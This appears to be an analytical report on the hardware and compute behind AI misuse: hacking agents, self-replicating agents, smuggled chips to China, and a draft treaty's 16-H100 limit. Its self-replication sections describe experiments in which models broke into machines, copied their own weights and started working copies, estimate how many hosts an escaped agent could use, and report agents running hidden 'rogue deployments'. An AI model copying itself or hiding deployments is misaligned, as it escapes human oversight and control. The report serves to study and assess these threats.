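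Separate attempts are worth making only if someone can easily tell which worked. A program can do this for an exploit by checking whether the attack obtained the file, but newly found flaws are harder to check. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes a search by the researchers behind CyberGym, a benchmark of vulnerability finding, in which AI agents produced 759 crashes in 60 software projects. People examined the crashes by hand and found nine previously unknown flaws, one for every 84 crashes. Assuming half an hour per crash, one person would need more than nine working weeks to go through them all, and doubling the number of agents would double the number of crashes to review.

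Models may take over some of the checking. In another of Anthropic's tests, GLM 5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of a human expert's attention over one day. This single trial gives no success rate, but it suggests that human checking need not always slow the work.

### Biology and influence campaigns

Hacking is the only field of misuse with available figures for cost, duration and success rate, at least for a few tasks. There seem to be no comparable public figures for biological weapons. The DNA search shows how much computing a large biological project can use, but it was ordinary science and most of the work was searching. Nobody has published how many tokens a model would need to give a person useful help with a pathogen, or how often the help would be correct, so we have no figure for total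 work to use in the formula. Laboratory work would also take time that more chips could not shorten.

Influence campaigns have the opposite problem, since the volume of text is easy to estimate and the effect is not. GLM 5.3 would write the 100,000 posts in Puri's example, about 5 million tokens, for $22 at its service price, equivalent to 7 to 11 chip-hours. A campaign aims to change what people believe or do, and there is no agreed rate at which posts achieve that. The formula can therefore be used to estimate the hardware needed to write a given number of posts, but not how many posts a campaign would need.

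## Self-replicating AI agents and the hardware they need

In the cases above, a person or a company had to find the hardware. An AI agent that copied itself onto other people's machines, or rented machines with money it had earned, would acquire hardware without a human planning it. Each copy would still need enough memory for the model's weights, so the model's size would determine which machines it could use.

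### METR's threat model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described this danger in July 2023 as "autonomous replication and adaptation". According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), METR used the term for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges. The framework did not require the agent to be able to steal its own weights.

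METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) found no decisive barrier to self-replicating AI agents reaching a large scale. It used 10,000 H100-equivalents as its marker for a dangerous population. Its authors disagreed with each other about the threat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists what an agent would have to do: make money, acquire computing power, install and maintain copies, and cope with changing conditions. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the population can grow.

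According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, an AI agent would need to be able to complete software tasks that take a person weeks in order to self-replicate. In 2025, GPT-5 completed half of the tasks that took a person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR has since estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months, which would bring it to about 37 hours, or one working week, by December 2026. The largest models are closest to the threshold, but they also have the fewest possible hosts.

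Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic no longer lists it as a reason for stronger safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that doesn't hold up releases. Meanwhile, success rates in AISI's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, though AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that they could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" inside these companies, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust. It expected this robustness to increase substantially within months. In August, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that frontier agents would probably be able to establish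 a lasting hidden deployment within six months.

Such a deployment would run on the developer's own chips, which can already hold the full model. The supply of outside machines matters only if an agent has left the company or started from weights that anyone can download.

### Two H100s, or one A100

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family by telling each one to break into another machine, copy its own weights there and start a working copy.

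| Model | Parameters | Chips needed | Rent per hour | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | two H100s | $5–8 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | one A100 | $1–2 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 35 billion | one A100 | $1–2 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 35 billion | one A100 | $1–2 | 0 of 25 |

The last column leaves out attempts in which the model refused the task. The largest model refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so its success rate over all attempts was only 7%.

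The largest model's weights took up about 119 GB, at roughly 8 bits per parameter, leaving 41 GB free on two H100s. At 4 bits, they would fit on one H100. Air and colleagues point out that the 27- and 35-billion-parameter models are also small enough for a top gaming card by Epoch AI's measure. But that measure assumes 4 bits per parameter, and the experiments used chips with 80 GB of memory, so the results don't show how well a compressed version would perform.

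In a separate test, the 27-billion-parameter model made three successive copies of itself across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one A100 or H100 GPU. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

The test conditions made suitable hardware easy to find. The researchers supplied every target machine, each with a suitable chip and enough disk space, and the instructions named the target. Each target had one simple flaw and none of the defences that a real system would have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding suitable machines that are both reachable and vulnerable. They say that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable chips so far.

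They also warn that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. In their tests, the closed models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied Qwen's weights because they had no access to their own. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but each success produced a working copy of Qwen, which is much weaker than Opus. Similarly, an escaped frontier agent that left its own weights behind could use small machines only by passing its work to a small model.

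### Getting the model to run

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured how much harder replication becomes when the copy needs its own working model. They gave an agent full access to machines with suitable chips, and it installed itself and started a local model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. When the copy could rely on a model running elsewhere, the agent installed itself in 93.8% of attempts.

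That is 22 successes compared with 30. With so few attempts, the true success rate for the first figure could be from about 50% to 80%. Guan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to installing and configuring the serving software, and expect better preparation to close much of it.

Air and colleagues' results also suggest this obstacle is temporary. Claude Opus 4.5 copied the Qwen weights to the target in 32 attempts but got the copied model to answer in only 6. Opus 4.6, released three months later, copied them in 35 attempts and got an answer in 29. The chips and weights were the same, so the improvement came from the agent's skill.

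An agent's skill helps less when the model doesn't fit on the available hardware. Both studies used models that run on one or two chips, whereas Kimi K3 needs between 8 and 32, depending on the chip type. With most types, the agent would have to run the model across several servers, which neither study tested. K3's files are also 13 times as large as those of the 122-billion-parameter model. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If all of that time was spent copying files, K3 would take about 7 to 13 hours at the same speed.

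### Counting the possible hosts

Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips over four financial years, most of them with at least 80 GB of memory. They divide $472 billion of data-centre revenue by prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. But the revenue Nvidia reported for those years ($15.0, $47.5, $115.2 and $193.7 billion) adds up to $371 billion. At the same prices, that would buy 9 to 15 million chips, or fewer, since some of the revenue came from networking equipment.

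Epoch AI's figures point to a lower number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world total in January, covering chips from five makers. Nvidia's share is more than half. Suppose it is two thirds, or 10 million H100-equivalents, and that half of this comes from Blackwell chips such as the B200 and B300, which each count as about 2.3. The number of Nvidia chips is then

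$$5\text{ million} + \frac{5\text{ million}}{2.3} \approx 7\text{ million}$$

Eight million chips is a reasonable round figure between the two methods' estimates. At eight chips per server, that makes one million servers, each able to hold eight copies of the 27-billion-parameter model, one per chip. Far fewer servers could hold K3, because among these Nvidia servers only those with B300s have enough memory on their own.

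If one million of the eight million chips are B300s, 125,000 servers could each run K3 alone. Eight times as many servers could run the small model. Linking the remaining servers in pairs, or in groups of four for H100s, would raise the number of K3 copies to between 340,000 and 560,000. All eight million chips could run eight million copies of the small model, 14 to 23 times as many copies.

The figure of one million B300s is an assumption, and the true number is rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 already makes up most of the computing capacity Nvidia sells. As the B300 replaces older chips, a larger share of data-centre servers will be able to hold K3. Small models will keep their advantage longer on workstations and gaming computers, which Epoch AI's sales figures don't cover.

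Most of these machines belong to large organisations. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle) accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025. An agent might still be able to use some of their machines, because some of these companies rent chips to customers who run their own software on them.

### What 10,000 H100-equivalents would take

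METR's marker is less than 0.07% of the world total in January. It corresponds to 1,250 servers with eight H100s each, or about 550 with eight B300s. On the H100s, an agent could run 10,000 copies of the 27-billion-parameter model or about 310 copies of K3. The B300s could hold about 550 copies of K3 and serve about 35,000 sessions at once, assuming 64 sessions per server as in OpenZeka's test.

A small model could copy itself fast enough to reach a population of this size. In the test across four countries, each copy took about 54 minutes. If every agent kept copying itself at that pace, one would become 10,000 in about 12 hours. This assumes that a new host is always available and that no attempt fails. Hosts would run short long before copying time became a problem.

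An agent could also rent its hardware. At Air and colleagues' price of $2.50 to $4 per H100-hour, 10,000 H100s would cost $220 million to $350 million a year. Renting hardware for one copy of the smallest model would cost $9,000 to $18,000 a year, while a B300 server for K3 would cost $160,000 to $210,000. K3's server can hold many sessions, so the cost per agent may be lower, but the agent would need far more money to start its first copy. Neither study tested whether an agent could earn enough to pay for itself.

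### The missing measurements

METR's claim that nothing decisive stands in the way of scale depends on how many of these machines an agent could actually use. For an agent that breaks into machines, the number is

$$\text{usable hosts} = \text{machines that can hold the model} \times \text{share reachable and vulnerable} \times \text{share with memory free}$$

Existing data give only a rough idea of the first term. Epoch AI breaks down chip sales by maker, model and date, and most of its estimates have a roughly twofold range. Counting hosts for K3 would also require data on how many chips each server has and which servers have fast links between them. For small models, the count would need to include gaming and workstation cards with enough memory.

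The other two terms matter more, and neither study measured them. A survey of internet-facing servers could estimate how many have suitable chips and known flaws. The last term depends on whether those chips have enough free memory, since a chip already filled by someone else's model has no room for another. Data-centre operators would have to supply that data.

Even approximate answers could settle much of the argument. An agent using a small model would need about 0.13% of a total of one million servers to reach METR's marker on H100s. An agent using K3 would need 0.44% of 125,000 B300 servers. If the combined usable share turned out to be 0.01%, neither agent could reach the marker by breaking into data-centre servers. At 1%, both could, and K3's size would not be a decisive barrier. Between 0.13% and 0.44%, the agent using the small model could reach the marker, but the one using K3 could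 not unless it also used linked groups of older servers.

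## How many agents a national fleet of smuggled chips could run

A self-copying agent has to find machines with enough memory for its weights, but a country can buy them. US export controls have barred Nvidia's best chips from legal sale in China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied many of them anyway. Nobody has an inventory of the smuggled chips, so estimates rely on customs records, court cases and the Chinese resale market. Each estimate can be converted into the number of agent sessions the chips could run.

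### Servers missing from Malaysia's records

When one country ships goods to another, both customs services record the value. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two records for servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is the estimate of smuggling. According to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the figures cover April 2024 to June 2025, and the servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, which is typical of AI servers.

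Stewart says the gap does not prove diversion, though it fits known smuggling cases. Trade records can differ for innocent reasons, because importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they were sent. A server built in Malaysia, sold to a firm in Singapore and then resold to China would produce the same gap. Smugglers could also use that route, so the records can't show whether the trade was innocent.

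Converting dollars to chips requires a price per chip. In the larger smuggling cases that Epoch AI has collected, the hardware cost $25,000 to $34,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. The high end comes from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, which reports the seizure of 30 servers. They were worth $400,000 each, or $50,000 per chip if each held eight. That gives

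$$\frac{\$3.2\text{ billion}}{\$25{,}000\text{ to }\$50{,}000\text{ per chip}} = 64{,}000\text{ to }128{,}000\text{ chips}$$

The recorded prices don't quite fit this estimate. The missing money would buy 21,000 to 40,000 servers at $80,000 to $150,000 each. With eight chips each, they would hold 170,000 to 320,000 chips at $10,000 to $19,000 per chip, far below the market price. Perhaps many of the servers held fewer chips, or the importers declared less than they paid. If they underdeclared, the range of 64,000 to 128,000 is too low.

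### Other counts of smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total smuggling by all routes through the end of 2025 in two ways. The first starts with twelve alleged cases, which add up to 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for nearly nine tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 chips, and Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has shown where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

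Epoch AI discounts these cases to allow for false or overstated allegations, then scales them up to account for undetected smuggling. It guesses that investigators have found a quarter of the total, but considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. It bases this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The second method is based on the Chinese resale market, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of dealers in 2024, between about 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sells in a year, between 204 and 12,000. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents. Combining the two methods gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

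| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniewicz, Malaysia only, at the prices above | April 2024–June 2025 | 64,000–128,000 | – |
| Center for a New American Security | 2024 | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 |

The last three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, projected forward from the estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI modelled its count of the resale market on the same work. The trade data are a useful check because they come from a separate source. In these data, a single route accounts for between a seventh and a quarter of Epoch AI's total, which is plausible given how often Malaysia appears in the known cases.

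Documented chips make up a tiny fraction of these numbers. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found 56 restricted chips in roughly half a year of Chinese universities' purchase records. They cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The report also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they come to less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap. Kondi says these findings almost certainly understate the trade, because the documents often don't name the chips inside a larger order.

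### China's tenth of the world's compute

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Those shares imply that China has about 9% of the world's computing power, or about 2 million of 22 million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI counted only 15 million worldwide in January 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report almost the same share from a later database built from customs records. They find that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records may miss some smuggled chips, though China's do include the Malaysian servers.

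China's own chips have not closed the gap in computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That helps explain why Chinese buyers pay up to twice the manufacturer's price for smuggled Nvidia hardware.

The smuggled share of the world total is shrinking even if smuggling continues. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power added each quarter doubles every nine months. If that pace holds through 2026, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 will make up little more than 1% of the world total by the end of that year.

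### From memory shipments to agents

In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers estimated how many agents the world's chips could run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session. The calculation has three steps:

1. Project how much high-bandwidth memory manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. Memory is the starting point because its supply limits how many AI chips companies can make.
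2. Divide by the memory in one GB300, which has 288 GB. The result is a number of GB300-equivalents.
3. Multiply by the number of sessions that one GB300 can run at once.

Stewart estimates that the chips could run about 30 to 170 million sessions of frontier models. Running day and night, these would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Because a full week is 4.2 times as long as a 40-hour working week, the unrounded range must be about 33 to 171 million sessions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is at the bottom of the range, with 30 to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper Chinese open-weight model.

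In a separate test, SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* describes a group of B300s, apparently eight, running 384 agent sessions of the model at once, or 48 per chip. Dividing 1.9 billion sessions by 48 gives about 40 million GB300-equivalents. Running 33 to 171 million frontier sessions on that many chips works out to 0.8 to 4.3 sessions per chip.

Both steps of that derivation can be checked. If the computing power added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, shipments from 2025 through 2027 would total about 130 million H100-equivalents. At 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB300, that is 52 to 57 million chips. The estimate of 40 million is lower, as a total limited by memory should be. For the number of sessions per chip, Umans served 64 users of Kimi K3 on 16 B300s, or four per chip, which is near the top of the frontier range. The figure of 48 is less certain, because SemiAnalysis chose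 384 sessions as a test load and the chips' limit at a given speed could be higher or lower.

Li and Bye's total is an upper bound, because they assume that every chip has a place in a data centre and runs agents all the time, with no time left for training. They also doubt that there will be enough paying work for that many agents.

### The smuggled fleet in sessions

Smuggled chips are older than a GB300, so the same method needs a count by type. Epoch AI's medians are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. It thinks about 83% of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s and the rest A100s, while the 2025 chips were split about evenly between that generation and Blackwells such as the B200. That makes roughly 310,000 older chips and 140,000 Blackwells. With 80 GB for each older chip and 192 GB for each B200,

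$$\frac{310{,}000 \times 80 + 140{,}000 \times 192}{288} \approx 180{,}000\text{ GB300-equivalents}$$

At 0.8 to 4.3 sessions each, the fleet could run 150,000 to 770,000 frontier sessions, or 8.6 million sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Comparing chips by memory alone overstates what the older ones can do, because they also read memory and calculate more slowly. NVIDIA says a rack of GB300s runs up to 20 times as many DeepSeek V4 Pro agents per megawatt as H200s. A GB300 draws about twice as much power as an H200, so each one would run up to 40 times as many agents. If 40 older chips did the work of one GB300, all 310,000 would add only about 8,000 GB300-equivalents to the 93,000 from the Blackwells. The total would fall from 180,000 to about 100,000.

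This discount is harsh because the 20-fold figure is for the fastest of three speeds in a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at which each agent gets at least 180 tokens a second. An agent that works through the night can run much more slowly. NVIDIA also tuned the GB300 system for the benchmark, while Artificial Analysis staff set up the H200s themselves and could probably have improved their performance, according to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The true figure for slower service probably lies between the two totals.

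| Fleet | Chips | GB300-equivalents | Frontier sessions | DeepSeek V4 Pro sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian gap, if all H100s | 64,000–128,000 | 18,000–36,000 | 15,000–150,000 | 0.9–1.7 million |
| All smuggling, by memory | 450,000 | 180,000 | 150,000–770,000 | 8.6 million |
| All smuggling, older chips discounted | 450,000 | 100,000 | 84,000–430,000 | 4.8 million |
| World shipments, 2025–2027 | – | 40 million | 33–171 million | 1.9 billion |

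The number of smuggled chips is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range runs from less than half the median to more than twice the median, which widens the frontier figure in the second row to between about 70,000 and 1.8 million.

No single owner controls these chips. One dealer told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time. An order of that size would make a poor training cluster but is ample for inference. Kimi K3 needs 32 H100s, so 256 could hold eight instances. Even the 56 chips in Kondi's university records would be enough for one instance if they were H100s in the same place. The fleet's total shows how much work China could get from smuggled chips if all their owners ran agents, but not all of them do.

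Smuggled chips also matter less for inference than their one-third share of China's computing power suggests. Until April 2025, Nvidia could legally sell China the H20, a chip with only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but 96 GB of memory. Epoch AI counts the almost $18 billion of H20s that China imported as 220,000 H100-equivalents. At 15% of an H100 each, that is about 1.5 million chips, with around 140 million GB of memory, nearly three times as much as the smuggled fleet has. The H20s would process long prompts slowly but would be better than H100s at generating answers.

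### A day of DeepSeek's service

Most of these figures rest on benchmarks, which are usually kinder to the hardware than real customers are. DeepSeek provided a rare look at a working service in March 2025, when it published the figures for one day of running its models V3 and R1. On average it used about 1,800 H800s. They wrote 168 billion tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user. The number of sessions in progress at a typical moment was therefore

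$$\frac{168\text{ billion tokens}}{86{,}400\text{ seconds} \times 21\text{ tokens per second}} \approx 93{,}000$$

or about 50 per chip. That is almost the same as the 48 in SemiAnalysis' test, on chips a generation older, but the work was much lighter. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens. In Artificial Analysis' recorded coding sessions, which are typical of agents, requests average 27,000 tokens and reach 131,000. If every smuggled chip did as well as DeepSeek's, the fleet could hold about 23 million short conversations with a model of V3's size. The 8.6 million agent sessions in the table are fewer because each one needs more memory and more reading.

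DeepSeek's figures also show that chips in real use run far below their peak speed. Its models use 37 billion weights per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations. Over the day, each chip wrote about 1,070 tokens a second and read about 1,700 new ones (more than half of the input was already in the cache). That is roughly 200 trillion operations a second, a tenth of the chip's 8-bit peak. When Epoch AI estimated how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace in October 2025, it assumed that inference ran at 5% to 30% of peak speed, a range that includes DeepSeek's figure. Dividing a fleet's peak speed by the operations per token will therefore overestimate the number of tokens about tenfold.

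### The fleet's power demand

Artificial Analysis uses agents per megawatt as its main measure because electricity increasingly limits how many chips a company can run. The benchmark replays coding sessions of up to 200 turns and adds agents until the system misses its targets. The result depends on which of three speeds each agent is promised. At the slowest, each agent must get 20 tokens a second and almost never wait more than ten seconds for an answer to begin.

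At 1.4 kW per GB300, a megawatt runs about 710 chips. At the sessions per chip derived above, those chips could run 34,000 sessions of DeepSeek V4 Pro or 600 to 3,100 of a frontier model. Like Artificial Analysis' figures, these count only the power used by the chips and their memory. Processors, network equipment and cooling add a good deal to the total.

The whole smuggled fleet of 663,000 H100-equivalents would need 440 MW, a little under a tenth of what New York City uses, by The Decoder's comparison. This estimate assumes about 0.67 kW per H100-equivalent, based on The Decoder's report that the 15 million counted in January needed over 10 gigawatts. Using the maximum power ratings of complete servers, about 1.3 kW per H100 and 1.8 kW per B200, raises the estimate to 650 MW before cooling.

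The fleet would be one of the world's larger data centres if it were all in one place. But it belongs to many owners, and an order of 256 H100s needs only about 330 kW. Power demand could reveal a national programme that gathered its chips at one site, but it would be little help in finding the same chips spread across a thousand ordinary server rooms.

### Whether stolen weights are worth having

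A country with such a fleet could also run weights it had stolen. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that costly inference makes weights less attractive to steal. The argument assumes that training compute stays at the level of GPT-4 while developers spend a hundred times more on inference for each task. The thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year.

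The argument depends on training compute levelling off, but it has kept growing. Grok 4's training run was roughly 25 times as large as GPT-4's, so a thief who takes a current model saves far more compute than in Ord's scenario. Inference compute per task has also grown, as the scenario assumes. Li and Bye's frontier figures already reflect some of that growth because they describe current models that reason at length.

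If the best use of a stolen model nevertheless took a hundred times more inference per task than those figures assume, the smuggled fleet's 150,000 to 770,000 frontier sessions would do the work of 1,500 to 7,700. That would be useless to a country trying to replace its office workers with agents. But a few thousand sessions may be plenty for a thief with only a few selected targets, which is the exception Ord allows.

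Buyers much smaller than a state could also run a fleet of that size. Without the hundredfold penalty, 3,000 frontier sessions need 700 to 3,600 GB300s, at most 2% of the smuggled fleet. Renting that many B300s would cost $14 million to $95 million a year. The Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each, so even 700 chips could run 34 to 51 jobs of that size a day. The claim that a few thousand sessions would be enough is still a guess for misuse other than hacking.

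Another reply to Ord is that high costs don't last. AI prices fall 13-fold a year, which Stewart describes as four times as fast as the fall for DNA sequencing. At that rate, a cost would fall a hundredfold in 22 months. But much of the fall comes from new models that do the same work with less computation, and a thief with one stolen set of weights gains only from cheaper chips and better serving software. The new models help the thief's rivals, and when one of them is open-weight, the stolen model loses most of its value.

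The value of the weights also depends on what the thief wants them for. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short post on possible motives, Banerjee thinks that selling public access to a stolen model would rarely be profitable, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could respond by releasing a better model. Another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts even that, since open-weight models are only months behind. Misuse with the safeguards removed is a more plausible motive.

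Banerjee also thinks stealing an unreleased model could be valuable if it greatly sped up the thief's own AI research. This would take many agents running at once, plus chips for their experiments, so Ord's point about cost does apply to a small group in this case. It applies much less to a state that can gather its smuggled chips, since Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents is comparable to what xAI had at the end of 2025. A thief without a fleet gets a model perhaps four months ahead of the best one anyone can download, and needs the same hardware to run either one.

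## A proposed treaty limit of 16 H100 chips, tested against inference

A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, California, would limit how many advanced chips anyone may keep without inspection, whereas export controls restrict who may buy them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each reach this limit, so it is low enough to affect someone who only wants to run a model.

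The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs of more than 10²². They would also ban further training of existing models that uses more than 10²³ operations. The chip limit is there to make these rules enforceable.

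### What owners of larger clusters would have to do

Any cluster above the limit would have to be in a facility that its government has declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to register the chips' location, type and number, and would have to update the register every 90 days. They would also have to give two weeks' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

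Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it truthfully. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

Running existing models, including Kimi K3, would remain legal under the draft. Large data centres could stay privately owned and keep serving these models, though a company with a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the many that are open-weight.

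### Why 16

The number depends mainly on how long a small cluster would take to break the training rules. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which gives 16 H100s about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

$$\frac{10^{22}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 7\text{ days}\qquad\qquad \frac{10^{24}}{1.6\times10^{16}} \approx 2\text{ years}$$

In less than a week, an undeclared cluster of this size could finish a training run that requires approval, but a banned run would take two years. The rule on existing models is weaker. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach its limit of 10²³ operations in 73 days, and useful fine-tuning takes far fewer operations. LMSYS's 12-hour training run on K3 used about 10¹⁹, roughly a thousandth of the amount that would require approval.

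The other reasons for choosing 16 are practical. Few individuals own that many H100s, so the limit would spare hobbyists. A lower one would be hard to enforce, because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be difficult to find. Scher and colleagues still say the coalition might have to reduce the limit to 8.

Repeating Grok 4's training run on 16 H100s would take about 1,000 years, so the limit looks very strict for training alone. But according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability threefold each year. If that continued for six years, the same cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in about 16 months. The chip limit would soon be too high without restrictions on research into more efficient training, so the draft treaty includes them.

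### Which models fit under the limit

The draft covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing speed (15,824 trillion 16-bit operations a second) or memory (1,280 GB). Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent people from spreading a training run over many small clusters, but for inference it matters more than the speed limit.

Any cluster that holds K3's 1.56 TB of weights in chip memory exceeds the limit, regardless of its speed. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter fits easily. The memory limit would allow up to 2.56 trillion parameters at that precision, but this would leave no memory for sessions.

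| Hardware | Model it can hold | Speed in H100-equivalents | Chip memory | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | Kimi K3 | 32 | 2,560 GB | Yes, by speed and memory |
| Two H200 servers | Kimi K3 | 16 | 2,256 GB | Yes, by memory only |
| One B300 server | Kimi K3 | 18–20 | 2,304 GB | Yes, by speed and memory |
| One H200 server | GLM 5.3 at 8 bits | 8 | 1,128 GB | No |
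| One H100 server | Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits | 8 | 640 GB | No |
| RTX 3060 and 768 GB of Optane | Kimi K2.5 at 4 bits | under 1 | 12 GB | No |

The B300 server is only slightly over the speed limit, but it exceeds the memory limit by 80%. Its speed comes to 18 H100-equivalents if each chip counts as 2.3, the figure used above for Blackwell chips, or 20 if each counts as 2.5, Epoch AI's figure for the closely related GB300. Two H200 servers, a documented set-up for K3, come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents because the H200 calculates no faster than the H100. The draft covers only clusters *above* 16, so without the memory limit the two servers would be exempt.

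Sixteen H100s could hold two instances of Kimi K2.6, with memory for about 1,000 sessions of 8,000 tokens. The Firefox attacks could also take place below the limit, since one server with 8 H100s can hold GLM 5.3 at 4 bits. Reducing the limit to 8 would make no difference, because one server would then be exactly at the limit.

The limit also applies to each cluster separately. METR uses 10,000 H100-equivalents as its marker for a dangerous population of self-copying agents, which would take 625 clusters of 16. Training one large model across those clusters would require them to exchange data constantly, and the draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second. Agents that each run their own instance don't need such links.

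### What a limit on speed alone would miss

Dropping the memory limit would be a serious mistake for inference, even though a single measure is simpler and Scher and colleagues think that speed matters most for training. The table shows the largest number of each chip that an owner could have without exceeding 16 H100s on each measure. It also includes memory bandwidth, which the draft doesn't limit. Bandwidth figures for the H100, H200 and B200 are from GMI Cloud, which rents out chips.

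| Chip | Limit on speed | Limit on memory (1,280 GB) | Limit on bandwidth (53.6 TB/s) | Fewest chips for K3's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| B200 | 6–7 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| B300 | 6–7 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 | 17 |

The H20 computes slowly but has 96 GB of memory, which it reads at about 4 TB a second. A cluster of 106 H20s would stay within the speed limit and have 10.2 TB of memory, enough for six sets of K3's weights. The memory limit allows only 13 H20s, too few to hold one set. China legally imported about 1.5 million H20s by the estimate above, so a speed limit would exempt large clusters of a chip that is already common there.

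The H200 shows how much memory matters even when computing speed stays the same. According to Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by an investment firm, the H200 produces up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100 when running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index, which showed the world's capacity to run agents growing faster than its computing power, also rates individual chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index, which uses the GB300 as its unit instead of the H100.

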